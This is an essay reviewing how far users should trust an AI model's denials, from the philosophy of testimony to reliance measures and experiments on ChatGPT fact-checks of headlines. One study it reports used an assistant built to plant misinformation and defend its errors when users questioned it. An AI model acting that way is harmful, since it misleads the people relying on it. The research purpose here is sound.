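Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong when a source covers a subject well enough, because lacking good evidence for a claim is then good evidence against it. They are inclined to think that Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, was not entitled to use the slogan against critics who pointed to the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

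An assistant that answers from memory about a major battle in 1815 meets all these conditions. Historians have covered the period thoroughly for two centuries and written so much about its major battles that a large model would almost certainly have learned of any real one.

The world's press reported Maduro's capture within hours, so a reliable source existed. A person who has heard nothing at noon may hear the news by evening, but a model won't unless it searches or its developer retrains it. If a person who follows the news has heard nothing by evening about the capture of a president, her ignorance is strong evidence that it didn't happen. The same ignorance in a model without a search tool is not strong evidence, because the model would lack the story however big it was.

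An assistant can also miss facts from well before its cutoff. The philosopher Axel Gelfert, whose work Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss, adds that information must spread beyond whoever first records it, as when a national newspaper relies on an international agency, which relies on its reporters. A model depends on a longer chain, in which someone must write the fact down, the developer must collect the page, and training must leave the model able to produce the fact when asked. Even then, the model may produce the fact on one try and not on the next, as with shubhamg's Frasier episode.

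An uploaded contract is a much easier case because the document is complete and no time needs to pass. The assistant only has to process every page before answering that there is no break clause.

Once a user has pasted a news article into the conversation, the assistant can no longer argue that it has seen no report of the event. It needs a reason to think the article is false. For an event dated after its training cutoff, the lack of earlier reports is not such a reason, because the training data would contain none whether or not the event happened.

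### Asking the same assistant again

A doubtful user may repeat the question. If each new denial counted as independent evidence, it would multiply her odds by 2/3 in the recent-event example. Five denials would then lower her confidence from 50% to 12%, and ten would lower it to 2%.

Counting a model's repeated denials as independent evidence is a mistake because they share a cause. If a school secretary has only Monday's sign-in sheet, asking her ten times whether Ms Okafor works there produces ten answers based on the same sheet. Similarly, a model whose training data end before an event has no information about it, however many times someone asks.

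The ratio for the second denial should assume that the first has already happened. It compares how often the assistant repeats a denial when the thing is real with how often it does so when the thing is unreal. If these rates were 95% and 97% (again, invented numbers), the second denial would lower the user's belief that the thing is real from 40% to 39.5%. This argument is based on how models work, and finding the true rates would require an experiment.

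Repetition adds evidence when each attempt could have found what the others missed. Oaksford and Hahn's participants found fifty studies more convincing than one, which makes sense if separate teams ran them. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* likewise treats agreement among several witnesses as corroboration, presuming that they are independent.

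A second assistant helps only if it gets its information from a different source. ChatGPT and Perplexity both denied that Maduro had been captured, but two assistants that answer from old text can be wrong for the same reason. Gemini's answer, which had 15 sources, was stronger evidence than any number of such denials. A changed answer from the same assistant can also be useful. If a model twice denies knowing an episode and then gives its title and plot, the user can look those up.

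### The case for deferring

So far the user has had to judge the assistant's word for herself. Some philosophers argue that people who insist on judging for themselves often end up with worse beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could investigate any one of them, but not all of them. Someone who tried to judge everything independently would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who listened to experts.

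According to Hardwig, B is justified in depending on A when B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B can rationally accept the result of A's investigation even if B could not carry it out or even follow it. Scientists depend on each other in this way too. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that a layman who recognises someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer without a special reason, such as evidence that the expert is biased or lying.

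Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* gives an even more general reason to defer, which is that someone else is better placed to find the answer to nearly any question.

Hardwig's formula requires B to have reasons to think that A has made the necessary inquiry. He would believe a service station attendant who has checked his oil, though the attendant is no expert. An assistant that denies this morning's raid in Venezuela without searching has not made the necessary inquiry, even though the model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and the user has read only two headlines. On whether the raid happened, the person in Matheson's better position is a reporter in Caracas, or even the user who has just watched the news.

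Hardwig also requires a chain of authority to end with someone who has the evidence. A reader could follow Gemini's sources back towards people who had seen the attack or taken part in it. ChatGPT's denial didn't trace back to anyone who had looked into whether a raid took place on 3 January. A denial deserves much more deference when it does have such a chain behind it, for example when fact-checkers have traced a hoax to its inventor.

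### Does the user need a reason to trust the speaker?

Philosophers of testimony, who study beliefs based on other people's word, disagree about whether a hearer must have some support for believing that the speaker is reliable, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Liberals, in a tradition that goes back to Thomas Reid in 1764, think she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason for doubt. Conservatives think she also needs positive reasons. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* explains that conservatives think this requirement protects hearers from gullibility.

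A liberal and a conservative would agree about someone who has read several reports of the raid, because the reports give her a reason to doubt the denial. They would disagree about someone who has seen no news and has never heard of a knowledge cutoff. A liberal could say she is justified in believing ChatGPT, even though the belief is false. A conservative would say she needs a reason to think ChatGPT is reliable about today's events, and that a long run of correct answers about school history is not one.

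The conservative demand seems a better fit for assistants. The liberal starting point is most plausible where people normally try to speak truthfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the basic problem for a context where speakers are expected to be truthful and the speaker mainly wants to inform. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. If so, a user isn't entitled to take an assistant at its word by default. She should treat it more like a thermometer, which she can trust within the range where someone has tested it.

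This need not make her suspicious of everything. Her experience with an assistant, and published tests of it, can give her good reasons to trust it on many subjects, but not on those where no one has checked its answers.

### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

An epistemic authority is someone whose judgement a person has reason to put above her own on some matter. Hauswald (2025) argues that AI can be one in a functional sense, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). A user's relation to an AI system resembles a layman's relation to an expert, because the system has information she lacks, she can't follow how it reaches its answers, and she defers to it. The same paper cites Kapania and colleagues (2022), who found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct whatever is at stake. This finding shows that people grant AI systems authority, but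 not that the systems deserve it.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that predictive accuracy doesn't amount to genuine expertise, disagreeing with some scholars who think people ought to rely on a system when it predicts very accurately. The paper draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen raises a related problem for research: the usual account of scientific knowledge relies on networks of trust between scientists, and AI tools that nobody can fully understand don't easily fit into it.

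A user who wants to know whether a camera exists can leave much of this dispute aside, because an assistant without genuine expertise could still be right far more often than she is, and an expert could be out of date. The more important question for her is how much of her own evidence to give up when the assistant contradicts it.

Preemptionism is the view that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons. It has some merit, since a patient who averages her cardiologist's diagnosis with her own guess will probably do worse than one who just accepts the diagnosis. *Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a total evidence account, on which a person adds the AI system's word to their other evidence.

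The two approaches give very different results when an assistant denies a recent event. A preemptionist who took the assistant as her authority would set aside the reports she had read and believe the denial. If she instead added the denial to her other evidence, as in the worked example, her confidence that the event happened would fall from 95% to 93%. To justify setting the reports aside, she would have to know that the assistant was an authority on this event, and she can hardly know that without finding out whether it had searched for information about it.

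## How is appropriate trust measured?

An AI assistant's denial deserves more belief on some subjects than on others. To test whether people take this into account, researchers have to record how people respond to both correct and wrong answers. Researchers developed most of their measures for AI advice in general, such as suggested labels for hotel reviews or bird photographs, so the measures need some adjustment for denials.

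### Why questionnaires and agreement rates mislead

The easiest method is to ask people how much they trust the assistant. But people can rely on an assistant without trusting it. They can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (0.425, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that their trust was appropriate, because someone could accurately report complete trust while following every answer, including the false ones.

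*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. It argues that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate.

Counting how often people agree with the assistant records behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they can tell correct denials from false ones. In an invented example, each person in two groups of 200 asks an assistant about something they believe is real, such as a camera or a battle. The assistant denies that it is real every time, correctly in 100 cases per group and falsely in the other 100. The discerning group accepts 80 of the correct denials and 40 of the false ones, while the indiscriminate group accepts 60 of each. Both groups accept 120 denials in total, so their agreement rates are the same.

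Both groups have an agreement rate of 60% (120 of 200 denials), although people in one group can partly tell correct denials from false ones and people in the other can't at all.

Agreement also includes people who would have given the same answer without the assistant. Some researchers therefore use the switch fraction, the share of people who change their first answer to match the assistant's. Everyone in the example starts out disagreeing with the assistant, so the switch fraction is also 60% for both groups.

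The most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, is the share of final answers that are right. It separates the two groups, since the discerning users are right 140 times out of 200 (80 correct denials accepted and 60 false ones rejected), or 70%, and the indiscriminate users 50%. But the result depends heavily on how often the assistant is right. If only 10 of every 100 denials were false, people who accepted every denial without thinking would score 90%.

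In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, so the higher score was not evidence that people had become better at spotting errors.

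### Weight of advice

Belief in a denial need not be all or nothing. Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the assistant's answer:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a camera exists. The assistant denies it, which researchers could treat as an estimate of 0%, and her confidence falls to 45%. She has moved 45 of a possible 90 points, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the denial would give a weight of 0, and believing it completely would give 1.

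If everyone in the example either believes the denial completely or ignores it, the average weight is 0.6 in both groups. To see the difference between the groups, researchers have to average correct and false denials separately. The discerning users then average 0.8 for correct denials and 0.4 for false ones, while the others average 0.6 for both.

The right weight also varies from case to case. By the Bayes' rule calculation, a user who was 95% sure of a recent event should still be 93% sure after a denial, a weight of about 0.02. If she was equally sure of an old, well-documented battle, her confidence should fall to 51%, a weight of about 0.46. A low average weight could therefore come from people who sensibly ignore denials of recent news or from people who are stubborn about history.

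### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues focus on cases where the person and the assistant disagree. Participants answer a question, see the AI system's advice, and then answer again. If the first answer differed from the advice and one of the two was right, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
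| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of people who follow the advice when it could correct their mistake. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share who keep their own answer when the advice is mistaken:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

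RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

For the discerning group, RAIR is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80 and RSR is 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60. For the indiscriminate group, RAIR is 0.60 and RSR is 0.40. Two of these formulas are misprinted in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. The weight of advice formula has its numerator and denominator swapped, and the RSR formula has the same sum in both, so it would always equal 1.

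Reporting RAIR and RSR separately can reveal a trade-off that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more good corrections (higher RAIR) than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they also gave up more right answers (lower RSR) than people who saw no explanation.

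RSR leaves out people who already agreed with the assistant, because counting them would overstate how often it changes minds. Suppose 50 more people receive false denials of something they already assumed wasn't real, and all of them go on thinking so. The assistant has changed nobody else's mind, but the share of people who accept false denials rises from 40% to 60% (90 out of 150), while RSR stays at 0.60.

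The exclusion leaves out some cases in which a denial does harm. A person who has seen one headline about Maduro's capture and doubts it may ask ChatGPT, read "That didn't happen", and stop looking. The denial has helped keep her wrong, but it doesn't affect either number. Raees and Papangelis describe another approach, used in two of their 22 studies, which keeps such cases and classes them as detrimental reliance. Researchers can detect at least part of this harm by also recording how sure people are before and after the denial.

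Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the assistant's may underestimate how easily a denial persuades people. In ordinary use, people don't write down what they believe before they ask an assistant, and doing so makes them think about the question first.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A user who accepts few false denials may be good at recognising them, or she may reject almost everything the assistant says. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint light, distinguishes between the two.

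The theory assumes that each denial convinces the user to some degree, and that she accepts it if her conviction exceeds some threshold. Correct denials are more convincing on average, but some false ones are more convincing than some correct ones. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average conviction that correct and false denials produce, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far her threshold is above the midpoint between those averages, so it is negative if she accepts denials readily and positive if she is hard to persuade.

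Let H be the share of correct denials that people accept, and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) is about 0.842 and z(0.4) is about −0.253. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The discerning group has a d′ of 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and a c of about −0.29. The indiscriminate group accepts both kinds of denial equally often, so its d′ is 0, and its c is about −0.25. The two groups are therefore almost equally ready to accept a denial and differ mainly in whether they can tell which denials they should accept.

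These measures are especially useful for testing a remedy. Suppose a third group sees a warning that the assistant makes mistakes, and accepts 60 of 100 correct denials and 20 of 100 false ones:

| | Discerning | Indiscriminate | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct denials accepted (RAIR) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False denials rejected (RSR) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All denials accepted | 60% | 60% | 40% |
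| Final answers right | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.25 | +0.29 |

The warned group accepts half as many false denials as the discerning group, so it would be accurate to say that over-reliance is halved, but d′ is the same. The warning has made people more suspicious of every denial without making them better at telling which ones are false. That might still be worthwhile if believing a false denial is much worse than doubting a correct one.

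These formulas assume that conviction follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and false denials. They also can't be used if people accept all or none of one kind of denial, because z is then infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. And d′ doesn't show why people succeed. If the invented cameras in an experiment have sillier names than the real ones, participants could get a high d′ without considering the assistant at all.

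### The calibration gap

A user may accept a denial with little confidence or with complete certainty, and the measures based on acceptance treat both the same. The calibration gap compares how sure users are that the assistant's answers are right with how sure the model is:

calibration gap = average user confidence − average model confidence

The model's confidence here is the probability it assigns to its answer, which its wording may not reflect. Suppose users in the example are on average 70% sure that the denials are right, while the model assigns the denials an average probability of 55%. The calibration gap is then 15 percentage points.

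Only half the denials are correct, so the users, who are 70% sure of them, are overconfident by 20 points, and the model, which gives them a probability of 55%, is overconfident by 5. Closing the gap between the users' confidence and the model's would remove most of the users' overconfidence. But if the model and the users were both 90% sure, the gap would be zero and both would be overconfident by 40 points. The gap measures how well the assistant conveys its uncertainty to the user, and it indicates whether the user's confidence is justified only if the model is well calibrated.

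Average confidence can also hide whether a user trusts correct denials more than false ones. If half the denials are false, a user who is 70% sure of every denial has the same average as one who is 90% sure of the correct denials and 50% sure of the false ones. Researchers can check for this difference by comparing users' confidence in correct denials with their confidence in false ones.

### What an ideal user could achieve

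A score of 70% might be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on what information users had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the AI system and the person are right in each kind of case, and always makes the better choice.

They also argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong, can lead to contradictions. Suppose an assistant issues 90 correct denials and 10 false ones, and users accept 86 of the correct ones and 9 of the false ones. Users make 13 mistakes, 9 of them by accepting false denials, which suggests over-reliance. But they are right 87 times and would have been right 90 times if they had accepted every denial, which suggests they relied on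 the assistant too little.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by defining over-reliance in terms of how often a person follows the AI system when the two disagree. Someone over-relies if this rate is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. This differs from the usual sense of over-reliance, which applies to single answers.

Suppose users in the worked example can see whether each denial concerns an old subject or a recent event. Ninety of the 100 denials about old subjects are correct, compared with 10 of the 100 about recent events. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0.

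- The baseline, R₀, is the best score from a blanket policy. Always accepting the denial and always rejecting it are both right half the time, so R₀ = 0.50.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal user's score. She accepts the denials about old subjects and rejects those about recent events, and is right 180 times out of 200, so R = 0.90.
- The difference between them, Δ = R − R₀ = 0.40, is the most that anyone could gain by judging case by case.
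- The discerning group's actual score, B, is 0.70, which is halfway between the baseline and the benchmark.

The ideal user accepts 100 of the 200 denials, while the discerning group accepts 120, so the group over-relies. To find out how much this lowers the score, Guo and colleagues calculate Rᵐ, the best possible score at the group's own acceptance rate. An otherwise ideal user who had to accept 120 denials would accept all 100 about old subjects and 20 about recent events. She would be right 90 times on the old subjects and 74 times on the recent events (2 of the 20 denials she accepts and 72 of the 80 she rejects), so Rᵐ = 164/200 = 0.82.

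The shortfall then divides into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.40 = 0.20

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = (0.82 − 0.70) / 0.40 = 0.30

The discerning users lose 20% of the possible gain by accepting too many denials (reliance loss) and another 30% by accepting the wrong ones (discrimination loss). The indiscriminate users accept the same number of denials, so their reliance loss is also 20%, but their discrimination loss is 80%. They therefore lose the whole gain and do no better than they would by following a blanket policy.

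This method can also weight mistakes by how serious they are. A researcher could give a larger penalty for wrongly believing that a drug recall never happened than for spending ten minutes looking for a camera that doesn't exist. When the assistant and the user are equally likely to be right, choosing either carries no penalty, whereas a simple count of errors treats that case the same as one where the better choice is obvious.

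The ideal user has an advantage over real users because she knows how often denials of recent events are false. A person who has never heard of a knowledge cutoff could reason well from what she knows and still have a large discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on the cause. Someone who is wrong about the system's accuracy may need information about it, while someone who has that information but ignores it may need a better display or more reason to pay attention.

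This approach seems well suited to false denials because they are more common for recent and obscure subjects, which gives users some basis for judging each one. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI system's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is better on average than the person, and never follow it if it is worse.

### Signs of over-reliance during a conversation

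All these measures depend on knowing which answers were wrong. In ordinary use nobody has marked the answers, so researchers have looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one such study, presented at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

The 77 participants, whom the researchers recruited at two universities, worked with an assistant based on GPT-4 that gave planted misinformation. They had three kinds of task, each with a limit of 15 minutes:

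- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The assistant recommended a wrong order.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The assistant's version contained 11 altered facts.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong ticket prices.

The assistant defended its errors when participants questioned them. For the summary and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, it was how much worse the participant did with the assistant than without it, relative to the other participants.

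A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They found 154 groups, of which 54 passed their checks for consistency, and 18 of those had markedly high or low over-reliance. From these they drew five patterns:

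- In trip planning, participants with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- In the summary and the trip, participants with low over-reliance often read the task carefully at the start.
- In the ranking, those with high over-reliance returned to the assistant's answer for each item, while those with low over-reliance read it and then did the ranking on their own.
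- In the summary, those with high over-reliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while those with low over-reliance changed particular words and phrases.
- In the ranking, nine participants with high over-reliance paused for a long time and then typed and revised messages to the assistant. Liu and colleagues interpret this as doubt that ended in acceptance.

One participant described arguing with the assistant about the ranking until "it convinced me". This pattern is the most relevant to denials, because the participants apparently suspected a mistake but questioned the assistant that made it instead of checking elsewhere. A user who responds to "That didn't happen" by asking "Are you sure?" does the same.

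The other patterns apply less well to denials. The planted errors were mostly false details that participants could copy into their work, but a denial gives the user little to copy. A user who believes the denial may close the window, which looks the same in a log as finding a satisfactory answer.

The evidence is also preliminary. Some patterns come from few people, and the high-reliance version of the third pattern came from seven. One of the consistency checks kept a group if its over-reliance scores did not differ significantly between the data used to form it and a separate test set. With small samples, this is weak evidence that the scores are similar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

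### Why conversations are harder to score

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older measures fit language models badly. Researchers designed most of them for systems that recommend a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. A conversation may have no such decision, since the assistant can influence how the user frames the problem over many turns. An answer can also be partly right, and a user may accept only some of its claims. For requests such as career advice, there may be no correct answer to compare the assistant's answer with.

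Proposed measures of appropriate trust include tracking users' reliance on the assistant from turn to turn, how much of its text they keep in their own writing, and whether they click on sources. Other proposals are to plant errors and to plot how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right.

The criticism is weaker for denials than for most assistant output. "That didn't happen" is a single claim that is either true or false, so RAIR, RSR and d′ apply to it fairly naturally. Repeated turns are still a problem, because a user may reject the first denial, paste in an article, and give up when the assistant calls the article a fake. An experiment that allows only one exchange would count her as having resisted the denial.

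Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to look at outcomes as well as answers, and suggest defining appropriate reliance as relying on the model and achieving the desired result. This definition could work badly for false denials. If a traveller believes a model's false claim that a restaurant doesn't exist, and has a good dinner somewhere else, her reliance would count as appropriate because she achieved her goal, even though she still wrongly believes the restaurant doesn't exist.

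### What a test of false denials would need

An experiment on false denials should randomise whether the denial is true, which is easy to do with an uploaded document. Researchers could write two versions of a lease, one with a break clause and one without, and give each participant one at random. Every participant asks the same question, and the assistant tells them all that there is no break clause, so only the truth of the denial differs.

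Researchers can't randomly assign whether a real event happened. Instead, they could pair obscure real things with invented ones and randomly assign each participant one from each pair. A separate group should first rate how plausible the items seem without seeing an assistant's answer. Otherwise, if people already find the real items more believable, researchers would mistake this for skill in judging denials.

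Researchers should write the assistant's answers in advance so that the wording stays fixed. A live assistant might search for one participant and not for another, or deny one item flatly and hedge about the next. Some participants should receive an abstention instead, such as "I have no record of this", so that researchers can measure how much of the effect comes from the denial itself. The assistant should also confirm that some things are real, or participants will soon notice that it denies everything.

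Participants also need different amounts of evidence of their own. Half could read a short news report about the item before they ask the assistant, while the others know only its name. Some reports should be mistaken, like Der Spiegel's premature obituary of George Bush. If 80% of the real items and 20% of the invented ones come with a report, a report multiplies the odds that the item is real by four. Researchers who tell participants these rates, and how often the assistant wrongly denies things, can compare each person's change of belief with the change calculated from Bayes' rule.

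Half the participants should be able to search. With two levels each of truth, evidence and access to search, there are eight combinations. Those who can search should all use the same saved copy of the web, so that their results don't change during the study. The software should record whether they search, what they type, which pages they open and whether they check before or after accepting the denial. These records are needed because the final answer alone can't distinguish a participant who searches, finds nothing and then accepts a false denial from one who accepts it without searching.

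The share of false denials affects the results too. If half of all denials are false, participants may learn to distrust the assistant more than they would in everyday use, where false denials are probably much rarer. Some groups should therefore see only a few false denials among many correct answers. This requires a large study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of false denials from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 350 independent judgements in each of the two groups they compare. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants each across all groups. Asking each person about several items helps, but one person's answers aren't fully independent.

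Finally, researchers should ask about the same items again a week or more later, without showing the assistant's answers. Some people who rejected a denial at first may have come to believe it after forgetting where they heard it, and some who accepted it may have learned the truth from the news. The follow-up should also ask how sure people are and whether they have looked up the answer since. Researchers could not correct participants until then, so they should choose items where a false belief would do no harm in the meantime, such as questions about minor novelists or discontinued cameras.

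## What happens to beliefs when an assistant is wrong?

No experiment seems to have fully tested what happens to people's beliefs when an assistant confidently denies a fact. The closest is *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), in which people saw ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. ChatGPT judged some true headlines false. Because a headline reports that something happened, that kind of error is a false denial or very close to one. Most other experiments concern wrong AI answers in general.

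### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

DeVerna and colleagues used 40 real headlines about US politics, 20 true and 20 false. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. For every headline, they told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. Three of the researchers then sorted the answers into "true", "unsure" and "false". The last column of this table is not in the paper, but it follows from the counts.

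| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines | Chance that a headline with this verdict is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| "Unsure" | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| "False" | 4 | 18 | 18% |

In its "unsure" answers, ChatGPT neither confirmed nor denied that the event had happened. It often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about whether it had occurred.

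The 2,159 participants resembled the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. In the belief group, 247 people saw an answer below every headline and knew it came from ChatGPT, while 241 saw only the headlines.

People who saw ChatGPT's answers were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines it had called false. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They were also 9.12 points more likely to believe the two false headlines for which it had answered "unsure", with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16 points.

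DeVerna and colleagues measured overall success by discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The six headlines just mentioned account for about 3.5 of those points (12.75 × 4/20 plus 9.12 × 2/20). The other 34, including 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly rejected, made little net difference.

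Another group could choose whether to see each answer. People who looked were about 17 points less likely than people who didn't to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly rejected, but 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines it had correctly rejected. Because people chose whether to look, these comparisons can't show what effect the answers had. Reading that a headline is false is unlikely to have made people believe it. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already formed an opinion and wanted to confirm it, or to see whether the AI was wrong.

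### Was it reasonable to follow the verdicts?

Half the headlines were true, so a participant who had no idea about a headline should have started at a 50% chance that it was true. After a "false" verdict, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 18%, so the headline was probably false. But four headlines that received this verdict were true. Shifting belief toward the verdict could therefore be reasonable on average and still mislead people about a particular event.

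ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts were abstentions, but they were also evidence that a headline was true. Half of all the headlines were true, compared with 87% of those marked "unsure". ChatGPT correctly labelled most of the false headlines as false and abstained on most of the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the true headlines were more recent, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training, which they call the "breaking news problem".

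A reader who knew about this pattern could have judged 34 of the 40 headlines (85%) correctly by believing every one ChatGPT marked "true" or "unsure" and disbelieving the rest. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, because it follows DeVerna and colleagues in counting every "unsure" as a mistake.

Nobody gave participants these rates, and they don't seem to have worked them out. If they had, they would have become more confident in all 15 "unsure" headlines, but the paper reports a significant rise only for the two false ones. It also reports that confidence fell significantly for true headlines called false but not for false headlines called false, perhaps because most people already disbelieved those. So the calculation shows that following the verdicts could be sensible, but it doesn't show that participants had a sensible reason for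 doing so.

It also depends on the even split between true and false headlines. Suppose someone's news feed contains 900 true headlines and 100 false ones, and the assistant makes mistakes at the same rates. It will call 180 of the true headlines and 90 of the false ones "false", so two thirds of its denials will be wrong. A reader who accepts them all would do better to ignore the assistant. A reader who was already 95% sure of a headline should still be about 81% sure after a "false" verdict.

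All of these figures come from a very small set of headlines. Only 20 were true, so the rate at which ChatGPT 3.5 wrongly rejected true headlines could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, which means the 18% in the table could be anywhere from 6% to 33%. The model is also old, since the researchers collected this part of the data in March 2023. In Dolan (2025), *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna himself calls the model "now outdated" and adds that participants saw only a single response, so a conversation might have gone differently.

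### The comparison with human fact checks

A further 300 people in the belief group saw fact checks that the researchers had written by hand. Their discernment was 18.06 points higher than in the group that saw only headlines. Most of this came from true headlines, which they were 15.63 points more likely to believe. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. (Dolan's article gives 18.06 as the rise in belief in true headlines, which is a slip.)

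The experiment doesn't isolate whether people learn more from humans than from AI, because the fact checks differed in more than their source. Each human fact check began with a clear statement that the claim was true or false, followed by the publisher's reputation and some supporting details. ChatGPT had confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, so its readers had much less to learn from. The researchers also didn't tell participants that a human had written the human fact checks, and they collected these responses a year later, after reviewers asked for them. A fair test of the source would give everyone the same text, telling some readers that a human wrote it and others that ChatGPT did.

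The comparison suggests that the greatest benefit of checking political news may come from confirming true stories. An assistant that wrongly denies true stories, or declines to judge them, loses most of that benefit even if it catches nearly every fake.

### A newer model that searches the web

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a comparable test using GPT 5.1 with live web search. The 705 US participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. Each chatbot drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and was instructed to adopt a matching viewpoint. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, while the 293 in the second chose one.

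These chatbots were much better at recognising true headlines than ChatGPT 3.5 had been, labelling between 80% and 91% of them correctly. But their mistakes still had a large effect:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

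A false denial lowered trust in a headline slightly more than a correct one did. People trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had more room to drop, and the larger drop doesn't mean they found false denials more convincing. But the results give no sign that people could tell false denials from correct ones. False denials also changed people's trust at least twice as much as false confirmations did.

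The study has weaknesses that DeVerna and colleagues' study doesn't. It had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change could come from thinking again. The researchers also didn't randomize which headlines the chatbots would get wrong. The verdicts on each headline were highly consistent, so the errors probably fell on a few headlines, which may have looked dubious anyway.

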